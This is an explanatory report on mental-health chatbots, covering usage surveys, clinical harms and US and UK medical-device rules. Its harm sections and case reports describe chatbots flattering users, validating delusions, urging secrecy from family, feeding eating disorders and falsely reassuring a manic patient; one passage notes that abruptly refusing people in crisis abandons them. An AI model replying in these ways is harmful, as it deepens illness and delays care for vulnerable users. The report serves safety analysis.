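# Mental-health chatbots: clinical safety risks and the standards that apply

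## What mental-health chatbots are and why they carry more risk than general chat

A mental-health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, by text or voice, to support their mental health. Some lead users through breathing or self-help exercises, some teach the basics of anxiety and depression, and some let users talk freely about whatever is troubling them. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA already imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a briefing for a medical informatics summit, Grando and Solomonides (2026) include in their definition that the support comes "typically without real-time clinician involvement". Much of the safety problem stems from the absence of a clinician during the conversation.

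Many people also get this kind of support from chatbots that weren't designed to give it, for example by describing a panic attack to ChatGPT. A safety assessment therefore has to consider how people use a product as well as what its maker intended.

### Four kinds of product

In a scripted chatbot, people write the replies in advance and fixed rules choose among them. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, a rapid review, describes the pattern as "if X, then Y". Woebot, a self-help app that its maker closed in 2025, was the best-known example. A clinician can read every possible reply before anyone uses the program. But the rules cover only what their writers foresaw, so other messages get replies that do not fit. According to the same review, users find chatbots that generate their own text more engaging and flexible, and rate their advice more highly.

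Purpose-built large language model (LLM) chatbots generate replies with a model trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of its input. One example is Ash, which Slingshot AI launched in 2025. The maker can steer the model with instructions, extra training and filters, but cannot fix the exact wording of a reply in advance. Developers say they train these products on mental-health data and therapeutic techniques, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (GAO-27-109184) of November 2026. The GAO also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised no chatbot for mental health care. These products are often less specialised than their marketing suggests. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note that many third-party products run on models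 from the large AI companies, so a therapy app may inherit a general model's tendencies along with its fluency.

Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. They may make no health claims, but someone who talks to a simulated friend every evening will eventually talk about feeling low.

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, answer questions on any topic. Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told the US Congress that their makers did not design them mainly for emotional support, but that many people use them for advice, therapy and companionship. Saltz and Leibowicz consider them the default "AI therapist" for many people in crisis, simply because so many more people have them.

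The boundaries between types of chatbot are loose in practice. The same model can power a tutor, a companion and a therapy app, and a user can start confiding in the tutor with a single message. The intended purpose that regulators consider can therefore differ from the actual use that matters clinically.

### How many people use them

GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they used a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025. That figure matches a November 2025 survey described in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Of the 1,727 members of a nationally representative online panel invited to take part, 1,009 answered. After weighting, 19.2% had used a chatbot for such advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide.

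That figure covers respondents who had *ever* sought such advice, so some of the use may predate 2025, the year of the survey. The researchers asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which could mean a bad day at school or a depressive illness. Regular use is much rarer, with about one respondent in twelve seeking such advice at least monthly.

Use seems to be rising quickly. An earlier survey by the same team, McBain and colleagues' *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), put the share at 13.1%. The later paper dates that survey to 2024, but the earlier one gives February and March 2025, so the share rose by almost half in about nine months. Some of the rise may come from a slight change in the survey's wording.

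*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found a far lower figure in England in almost the same months of early 2025. Of 24,132 pupils, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, only 2.7% said they had used an AI platform for mental health support in the past year. A real fivefold difference between English and American teenagers is unlikely. The English survey asked where pupils had gone for mental health support and listed AI among many options, such as websites and specialist services, and the researchers think this lowered the figure. A teenager who asked ChatGPT how to stop worrying about an exam might well say yes to the American question but no to the English one. The surveys also differ in period, age range and sampling, and the English schools were not a random sample.

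The best recent figures for adults come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a nationally representative survey of 5,119 US adults that Pew Research Center ran in February 2026. It found that 10% ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support.

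Other estimates are far higher. Wei told Congress that recent surveys suggested 25% to 50%. Much of the gap arises because some figures are shares of all adults and others are shares of chatbot users. About half of the adults in the Pew survey use chatbots, so its 10% of adults is roughly 20% of chatbot users. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on about 27%, but warned that the field has no agreed definition of mental-health use. A safety document that cites a usage figure should also include the survey question behind it.

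The surveys agree more on who the users are than on how many there are, and who they are matters more for safety. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that a quarter of 2,020 of its own students had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months, as had over a third of those with very low wellbeing. Okechukwu and colleagues found higher use among pupils who were often lonely, had ever self-harmed or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among people with a past or present mental health condition, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites usage rates of 49% in a US sample of 499 and 38% in a Dutch sample of 771. These are not random samples either, but a developer who plans for a user of average health is probably underestimating how unwell the users are.

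### The shortage of human care

Part of the demand comes from people who cannot get other care. In the United States, over half of counties lack psychiatric services, and the system meets only 27.2% of estimated need, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. McBain and colleagues' earlier paper notes that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, and 40% of those received no mental health care. In England, the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026) reports that only about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, which is still mostly medication rather than therapy. Mental Health UK's *Artificial Intelligence and mental health* describes waits that sometimes reach 18 months. A chatbot answers at once and is often free. The same charity found that some people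 also use chatbots because they are uncomfortable talking to friends or family.

Scarcity does not fully explain why young people use chatbots for support. Of the English pupils who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also found support elsewhere, and nearly half had used formal services. In the American survey, young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to consult a chatbot. Most of these users have other help as well, but about 8% of the English users had turned only to AI, which is worrying because nobody else is placed to notice if they get worse.

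### What separates this setting from general chat

Conversations about mental health lack most of the protections that catch a chatbot's mistakes in programming. When a chatbot gives a programmer faulty code, the code usually fails, the programmer notices, and somebody fixes it.

Users of mental-health chatbots range from mildly stressed to acutely unwell. Some of the acutely unwell have suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, which range from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety test for chatbots, cites a report by OpenAI that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or a plan in conversations with ChatGPT. That was about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. For acutely unwell users, a chatbot's error may be irreversible, because a later software update cannot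 help someone who has died or undo the relapse of someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

A user harmed by a chatbot's error may also be the person least able to notice it. People with psychosis lose contact with reality, for instance by hearing voices or holding firmly to a false belief, and the belief feels true to them. If a user is convinced that the neighbours are spying and the chatbot agrees, the reply will not look wrong to them. Similarly, the hopelessness of depression tends to feel like an accurate reading of the facts.

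This makes user satisfaction a poor measure of safety. In McBain and colleagues' survey 91.7% of users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, and the researchers themselves suggest that flattery may account for some of that. (The English pupils, who had a neutral option, were cooler: 55.9% chose "helpful", 12.8% "unhelpful".)

These systems have a known tendency towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and praising them when they should be corrected. People like this trait in ordinary chat, where it is at worst a mild irritation, but it can be a fault in mental health care, which sometimes requires disagreement. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), one of the most widely used talking therapies, teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts, test them against the evidence and change the behaviour that keeps a problem going. A therapist who confirmed every thought would not be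 doing CBT. GAO notes that no single setting turns sycophancy off, so developers have to reduce it through many settings, including the instructions and the reward signals they use in training.

It is also hard to recognize when a user is at risk, because people at risk often do not say so directly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe signs that clinicians listen for, such as a person's sense of being a burden to others or of no longer belonging anywhere, which can be expressed without mentioning death. They add that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. Belli and colleagues observe that a user may disclose suicidal thoughts in passing, after many exchanges about something else, so a check on single messages can miss a risk that is clear from the whole conversation.

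Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), based on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots as they stood in November 2025, found that they had improved with explicit suicide and self-harm content but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. Newer models have since replaced those versions, so the result should not be read as a score for today's products. It does show that plain statements are easier for chatbots to handle than the full range of conditions. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that no one can predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide, so chatbots should not be compared with an infallible clinician.

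People often use chatbots for mental-health advice privately and repeatedly. Among young Americans who had done so, almost two-thirds had told no one, and around 6% sought such advice daily or almost daily. Belli and colleagues note that a response that is harmless once can become harmful when the chatbot keeps giving it while the underlying risk goes unaddressed.

Usually no clinician monitors a mental-health chatbot's conversations. Clinicians have a duty of care, a legal and professional obligation that includes acting when a patient is in danger, and they can call a colleague, a relative or an ambulance. A chatbot can do only what its maker built it to do, which is often just to display a phone number. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll in which 88% of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists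 raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight. The poll is small and its respondents have a professional stake in the answer, but most products do lack this oversight.

Saltz and Leibowicz argue that refusing to engage may also do harm, because a system that cuts off a conversation with someone in crisis in effect abandons them. A developer whose chatbot answers every mention of sadness with a helpline number and then stops responding therefore replaces one risk with another.

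### The example app

This report uses an invented example app to make these problems easier to discuss. The app runs on an LLM and offers CBT exercises by text to adults with low mood. It has 100,000 users a week, and no clinician reads the conversations as they happen. Its maker did not intend it for people in crisis but cannot prevent them from opening it.

Suppose a CBT exercise asks a user to write down an upsetting event and the thought that came with it. She writes that she missed a deadline and that everyone would be better off without her. CBT often deals with sweeping conclusions drawn from small failures, and the app could help her look for evidence against this one. But the thought may also be an indirect sign of suicidal ideation, so the app should ask her about that first.

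Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as the app treating a sign of suicidal thinking as routine exercise material. *Harm* is the injury to body or mind that may follow. For example, if nobody asks the user what she meant, she may not reach help and may attempt suicide. *Risk* combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. A developer can act on each part separately, for example by making the misreading rarer, or by keeping a route to human help visible on every screen so that a misreading is less likely to end in injury.

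The likelihood of harm also depends on how many people use the app. If users of the example app disclosed suicidal intent or plans at the rate implied by OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, about 150 would do so every week. The true number would probably be higher, because the app recruits people with low mood while ChatGPT serves everyone. It would also exclude users who, like the woman with the missed deadline, never say it outright.

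## The ways a conversation can harm someone who is unwell

Anyone starting a hazard log, the running record of what could go wrong with a product and how badly, will find many proposed harms to enter but very little data on how often they happen. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) compiled the fullest inventory so far in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They searched the literature up to November 2025 and kept 119 papers. They identified 22 types of harm from the 32 papers that discuss harm in general terms, and sorted them into five categories: psychiatric harm such as worsening psychosis, harm to behaviour and relationships, harm to thinking and learning, unsafe output, and structural problems such as poor data protection.

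Diel and colleagues also counted how many of the 32 papers mention each harm. Data security is mentioned most often, in 13 papers, while false information and bias appear in 12 each and sycophancy in nine. These counts measure what academics have written about, so it would be a mistake to copy them into the likelihood column of a hazard log. Diel and colleagues say that the rate of each harm, and its effect on users, is still unclear. In 18 of the 29 empirical papers on mental-health support, researchers graded chatbot replies to invented messages, which shows what a model may write but not what a reader does next. The harm with the strongest evidence in the review is a decline in people's own cognitive performance after they hand tasks to a chatbot, which is probably the least urgent harm for someone in a crisis.

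### Missed or worsened suicide risk

The woman with the missed deadline shows how a chatbot can overlook suicidal thinking. A chatbot can also make it worse while sounding kind. Suppose a depressed user writes that nothing will ever change, and the chatbot replies that anyone would feel trapped after such a year. The reply acknowledges her feeling, but she may take it as agreement that she *is* trapped. A therapist would accept the feeling, leave open whether she is trapped, and ask directly about suicide. A model that tends to agree may accept the feeling well but never ask about suicide.

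In the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed, chatbots typically gave adequate safety information when a question was openly about suicide. They were less reliable at judging severity, and rated some simulated cases as more or less serious than mental health professionals did. Some of that work dates from 2023 and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Evidence about deaths comes mainly from the press and lawsuits. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* covers 71 news articles about 36 cases, in which suicidality was the most common outcome. Journalists choose cases because they are shocking, and few have access to medical records, so the articles document allegations and cannot be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

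Clinicians' accounts suggest that the danger usually builds slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that risk rarely appears at a single moment. Some of these users sleep badly and withdraw from other people long before anything in the chat looks unsafe.

### How reasonable replies add up to a harmful conversation

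An LLM writes each reply to fit the conversation so far and any instructions or stored notes the product adds. Suppose a user writes that a colleague is hiding messages for him in ordinary work emails, and the chatbot answers that this must be stressful and that it makes sense to trust his instincts. Sycophancy makes such a reply likely, and a reviewer who saw only this exchange might well approve it.

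The user then treats the reply as a second opinion. But all the chatbot's information about the colleague came from him, so the reply only restates his own belief more fluently. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which people preferred and trusted flattering replies, and became more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with others.

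He writes again, with more detail and more conviction. The conversation now contains his firmer claim and the chatbot's earlier agreement, and a reply that fits both will tend to go a little further than the last. Diel and colleagues report that this loop is called *bidirectional belief amplification*.

Stored memory can carry the loop into the next conversation. If the product has saved a note that a colleague is targeting the user, a new chat next week starts from that premise instead of starting fresh. A chatbot is also available all night, so the user may lose sleep, which is itself a risk factor for psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism of this kind, in which a person's vulnerability and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. They describe the mechanism as provisional.

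The loop has some experimental support. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracked delusion-related language over the course of conversations. This language escalated substantially less when the chatbot's replies depended on a running score of it in the user's messages, as one would expect if the replies were helping to drive the escalation.

A chatbot's early caution can also carry through a conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in simulated conversations with users whose delusions grew. In one, the model told a lovestruck user early on that it was an AI assistant and not his soulmate. Once it began offering help, it continued, and by the twelfth turn it was urging him to call an emergency number. The first few replies may therefore matter a good deal. The models did worse when the danger was implicit, and all of them handled one scenario badly, in which the user planned a cult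 but called it a commune or retreat.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that single-message tests cannot detect this cumulative deterioration. Diel and colleagues add that simulated tests usually begin with an empty chat, whereas real users bring their history.

### Delusions and mania

The press calls the most discussed of these harms "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines it as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use, and notes that it is not a recognised diagnosis. Three themes recur in the reported cases: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a belief that the AI is conscious or divine, and a belief that the AI returns the user's love. Some cases involve mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people sleep little, talk fast and may believe they have extraordinary gifts.

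An invented exchange with the example app shows how a conversation can cause harm even when no single reply is outrageous. The user is 24, and the app's only information about his health is that his mood is low. On Monday he writes that his neighbours close their windows whenever he comes home. The app replies that this sounds unsettling and that he is clearly very observant. A clinician would have left out the compliment and asked how long this had been going on, how he was sleeping and whether he felt safe, because a new suspicion in a young adult can be an early sign of psychosis.

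On Tuesday he reports that the windows close in a pattern. The app offers him a standard CBT exercise, writing down the evidence for and against the thought. This is sound practice for someone who suspects that his boss dislikes him, but it leads this man to watch the windows and fill three pages of a notebook with timings. The clinician would not have asked him to gather evidence on his own, and by this point she would have been arranging an assessment.

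A week later the app opens by asking whether the neighbours are still signalling to each other. Its stored note left out "he thinks" and so records his belief as fact. He says that they are, that he has barely slept since Saturday, and that he has stopped telling his sister because she says he is ill. The app answers that it is healthy to share things only with people who take him seriously, which might be decent advice for someone with a cruel sister. The clinician would have recognised that he was cutting off the one person who had noticed he was unwell. She would have asked whether he meant to do anything about the neighbours, tried to involve the sister, and made sure somebody saw him that day.

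In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to develop criteria for marking such replies. A reply should suggest professional help, and it should not label the belief as delusional, validate it, expand on it or challenge it. They advise against challenging it because the user may go looking for more proof. The app validated the belief on Monday, helped him build on it on Tuesday and never mentioned a doctor. It could have said that this sounded frightening and exhausting, that it had no way of knowing what the neighbours were doing, and that he should see a doctor soon, perhaps with his sister.

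Not everyone would fault a chatbot for challenging a user's belief. *The Psychogenic Machine* credits a model for flatly denying that it was the user's soulmate. The two positions may be compatible, since a chatbot has good grounds to correct a claim about itself but not to judge a claim about the user's neighbours. Developers still have to choose between them, because a test that rewards challenges will rank the same models differently from one that penalises them.

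### What the published cases contain

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) examines the complete transcript of one patient's conversation. The man, in his thirties and with no psychiatric history, came to an emergency department in England about a week after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model he was using, gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not leave his job without a plan. It also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked why he was in hospital, it said that others could mistake an inner awakening for mania. The transcript doesn't show him asking for this kind of support, though he may have done so in another chat. Shah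 and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone 36 hours without sleep when she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. It first warned her that it could not replace him or download his consciousness. Over another sleepless night, it began discussing "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with treatment but returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much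 harder to manipulate, and the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Physical illness complicates other cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose phone held thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors looked for a physical cause.

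The case hardest to attribute to other causes is that of a Danish student in his twenties who had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. The chatbot repeatedly confirmed this belief and urged him not to tell people who would not understand. He was under strain from serious illness in his family and a thesis he had to finish, but he was sleeping about eight hours a night. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. He and his psychiatrists both believe that the chatbot helped cause the episode.

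### What health records add, and what they say about cause

Case reports cannot show how common these harms are. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. In 18, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. Only three were classified as previously healthy people with new symptoms.

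The 0.013% is best read as a minimum, because a case counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The denominator also includes people in treatment for every sort of problem, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk to someone already prone to psychosis. Bergson and colleagues consider it consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's estimate includes users whose signs have any cause, so the two figures measure rather different things.

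Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search through the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. It identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The harm involved delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, suspects there are many more cases of harm, but the researchers say the study does not establish cause.

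Neither study could have shown that chatbots caused the breakdowns. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little, talks a great deal and wants company at night, so we would expect heavy chatbot use just before a breakdown even if the chatbot had no effect. Doctors check a suspected side effect of a medicine by seeing whether the symptoms fade when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient starts again. The published cases do not allow that check. Shah and Morrin's patient lost access to ChatGPT at about the time he stopped taking drugs, began olanzapine (an antipsychotic) and started to sleep. Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented sycophancy problem, but chatbot use was also growing fast in those years.

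Chatbots may mostly reveal or speed up an illness that was already developing. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarm may be a moral panic. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in their case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be its sole cause.

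The opposing view is that a chatbot differs from a radio or a television because it answers. Pierre and colleagues read their patient's chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had facilitated or mediated the formation of her delusions. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* takes a middle position. Psychosis often begins when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, meets an underlying vulnerability, and a chatbot that reinforces someone's thoughts could be a new kind of trigger. This seems the most defensible reading of the present evidence, although the Danish student's case suggests that the vulnerability can be slight, or at least invisible.

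The dispute matters less for product safety, because speeding up a psychotic episode is also a serious harm. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. An app that asks new users whether they have ever had psychosis, and turns away those who say yes, would have admitted most of these 28 patients.

To get better evidence on cause, researchers would need to compare chat logs with medical histories and see whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans for such a study with Stanford University.

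### Advice that feeds an eating disorder

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took its wellness chatbot, Tessa, offline after it gave weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. Such tips are ordinary in a fitness app but dangerous for someone who is already starving themselves, and a text chatbot cannot see who is reading. The user may not correct the chatbot, because a person with anorexia often wants this advice and can ask for it in the ordinary language of healthy eating.

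A specialist charity backed Tessa, and its users' illness was known in advance, so neither expertise nor a narrow purpose was enough protection. Diel and colleagues cite later work that found harmful replies about eating disorders in real conversations between patients and chatbots. The example app would face the problem whenever a user with low mood set a goal of losing weight, since helping people pursue goals is part of CBT.

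### Reassurance, avoidance and dependence

Some harmful conversations contain nothing false or shocking. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive fears and perform rituals to relieve them, and one common ritual is asking for reassurance. Each answer brings relief, which strengthens the urge to ask again. Friends eventually tire of answering, and a therapist will help the patient go without an answer. A chatbot will correctly tell someone that a door handle was safe to touch as many times as they ask. Avoidance works in much the same way. A socially anxious user can have the chatbot write every excuse for not going out, and each excuse makes the next invitation harder to accept.

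The evidence on obsessions and compulsions is limited. The Danish records include a few patients with these symptoms, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* warns that chatbots may become sources of reassurance but calls the research preliminary.

There is more research on emotional dependence (36 of the 119 papers in Diel and colleagues' review), but most of it only shows that dependence and poor mental health occur together. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned type of use made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that the link exists more because unhappy people seek out chatbots than because chatbots make them unhappy, which is only partly reassuring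 for an app that recruits people with low mood.

There is reason to doubt estimates of how common dependence is. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 users scored as lightly to moderately dependent, but researchers have often adapted such questionnaires from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against a clinical assessment. Diel and colleagues also caution that a bond with a chatbot can be harmless or even pleasant. Users' reactions to losing a chatbot show most clearly how strong these bonds can become. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. Closing or substantially changing a product is therefore also a hazard that its maker has to manage.

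### False diagnosis and delayed care

A chatbot can present a normal emotional reaction, such as grief, as a clinical disorder, which Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) call overpathologising in *MHSafeEval*. One paper in Diel and colleagues' review raises the concern that agreeable replies may then strengthen users' identity as patients instead of helping them get better.

Wrongly ruling out an illness can be more dangerous than wrongly suggesting one. When Shah and Morrin's patient asked what mania was, ChatGPT told him that it usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. The claim about insight is reasonable textbook knowledge, but ChatGPT used it to rule out the illness he had, based on a few typed messages and without being able to observe his speech or behaviour.

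False reassurance of this kind can delay treatment. The same patient refused olanzapine in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as one of his reasons. His doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with first-episode psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on medication, while he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. This only raises the suspicion that the chatbot use interfered with his treatment, since many patients respond poorly to a first antipsychotic.

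A chatbot can also delay care without giving bad advice. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots may create an illusion of human help and postpone referral while depression and suicidality increase. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients who do see a doctor disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have discussed with it, which can leave the doctor without important clinical evidence.

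### Stigma and unequal treatment

All these hazards may affect some groups more than others. LLMs learn from text that contains a good deal of prejudice about mental illness and relatively little writing by some of the people who have it. Several of the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed found stigmatising replies, poor cultural sensitivity or less empathy towards certain demographic groups. Invented information may also be a bigger problem for people who do not write in English, because the models were trained on less text in other languages.

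If a user writes that only weak people take antidepressants, a sycophantic chatbot may agree, which can add to the stigma and lead the user to put off seeing a doctor. An average safety score can hide differences between groups of users. If the example app recognised indirect signs of suicidal thinking in standard English but missed them in a second-language speaker's phrasing, its average score might barely change, because second-language speakers would be a small share of its users.

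## Deciding whether the chatbot is a medical device

The law may treat one app as a medical device and another as an ordinary consumer product, even if both offer the same CBT exercise in the same words. The classification depends mostly on the *intended purpose* (*intended use* in US law), which is what the maker says the product is for. It also depends on what the software does. In Britain, for example, an app that only displays the chapters of a self-help book usually falls outside device law, even if the book is about depression. A maker needs to settle both points early because they determine whether anyone outside the company has to check the product before release.

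A chatbot's intended purpose depends on more than the wording of its label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. According to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisory committee, evidence of that intent may include the company's statements, the product's design or how it is distributed. The EU's legal definition of intended purpose includes promotional and sales material.

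The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also considers websites, social media and advertisements when deciding whether a product has a medical purpose. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* gives the example of a product whose website mentions only better wellbeing, but whose social media posts suggest that it lowers the risk of depression. MHRA infers a medical purpose from the posts. The manufacturer must then either treat the product as a medical device, or remove every such suggestion and make sure that health professionals are not recommending it. App-store listings are promotional material too, so adding "beat depression" to one may change the product's legal status.

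### United States

Under US law, a device is an article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. Some other software meets the definition but poses so little risk that FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. One of FDA's examples is an app that gives people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

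Most makers of mental-health apps who want to stay outside device regulation rely on FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency reissued on 6 January 2026. The policy covers low-risk products that make only wellness claims. A maker may claim that its product helps with stress, relaxation, sleep or self-esteem if the claim mentions no disease. A claim may mention a chronic disease only to say that a healthy lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only if the connection is generally accepted in medicine. FDA therefore allows a claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise may help someone live well with anxiety, but not a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

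A stricter passage in the same guidance is hard to reconcile with the anxiety example. It removes wellness status from products whose labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or gives treatment guidance. The passage follows a discussion of sensors that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, so FDA may have meant it only for those, but the wording is general. If it does apply to chatbots, an LLM could make claims that nobody at the company approved, because the model writes much of what appears in the interface. A reply such as "this sounds like major depression, and these exercises will treat it" is arguably such a claim.

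FDA's test for low risk is hard to apply to chatbots. A product fails the test if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The guidance gives sunlamps, lasers, implants and electrical brain stimulation as examples of risky products, and doesn't mention chatbots or AI. A maker could argue that text on a screen is unlike any of these, but FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it already regulates computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. An app that delivers CBT therefore has a weaker case for being low risk than one that plays soothing music. Even if the policy covers a product, FDA warns that this does not establish that the product is safe or effective.

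The other policy that makers may hope to use is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January 2026, about three weeks after the previous version. It explains when software that advises health professionals is not a device. Such software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
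- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition. FDA considers software a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a health condition, although its other policies, including the one on general wellness, may still apply. The exclusion could cover a tool that reads a therapist's notes and lists treatment options with the evidence for each. It probably would not cover one that warns the therapist that a patient is likely to attempt suicide that night, because FDA does not apply the exclusion to urgent decisions that leave a professional too little time to check the software's reasoning.

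A chatbot is most clearly a medical device when its maker offers it to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition, and FDA counted such "AI therapists" as devices in its 2025 briefing. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper changes no policy and does not address whether FDA would need new legal powers.

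### United Kingdom

Under the MHRA's guidance, makers consider whether the product has a medical purpose and, if so, whether it has enough functionality to count as a device. The current version, 1.3 (July 2026), changed only an entry about a voice transcription tool.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task and targets a clinical condition or symptom. The MHRA's list of clinical tasks is broad and includes screening, tracking, psychoeducation, digital CBT and "AI therapist", so whether a product has a medical purpose usually depends on its target. For example, software that tracks anxiety has a medical purpose, but software that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not.

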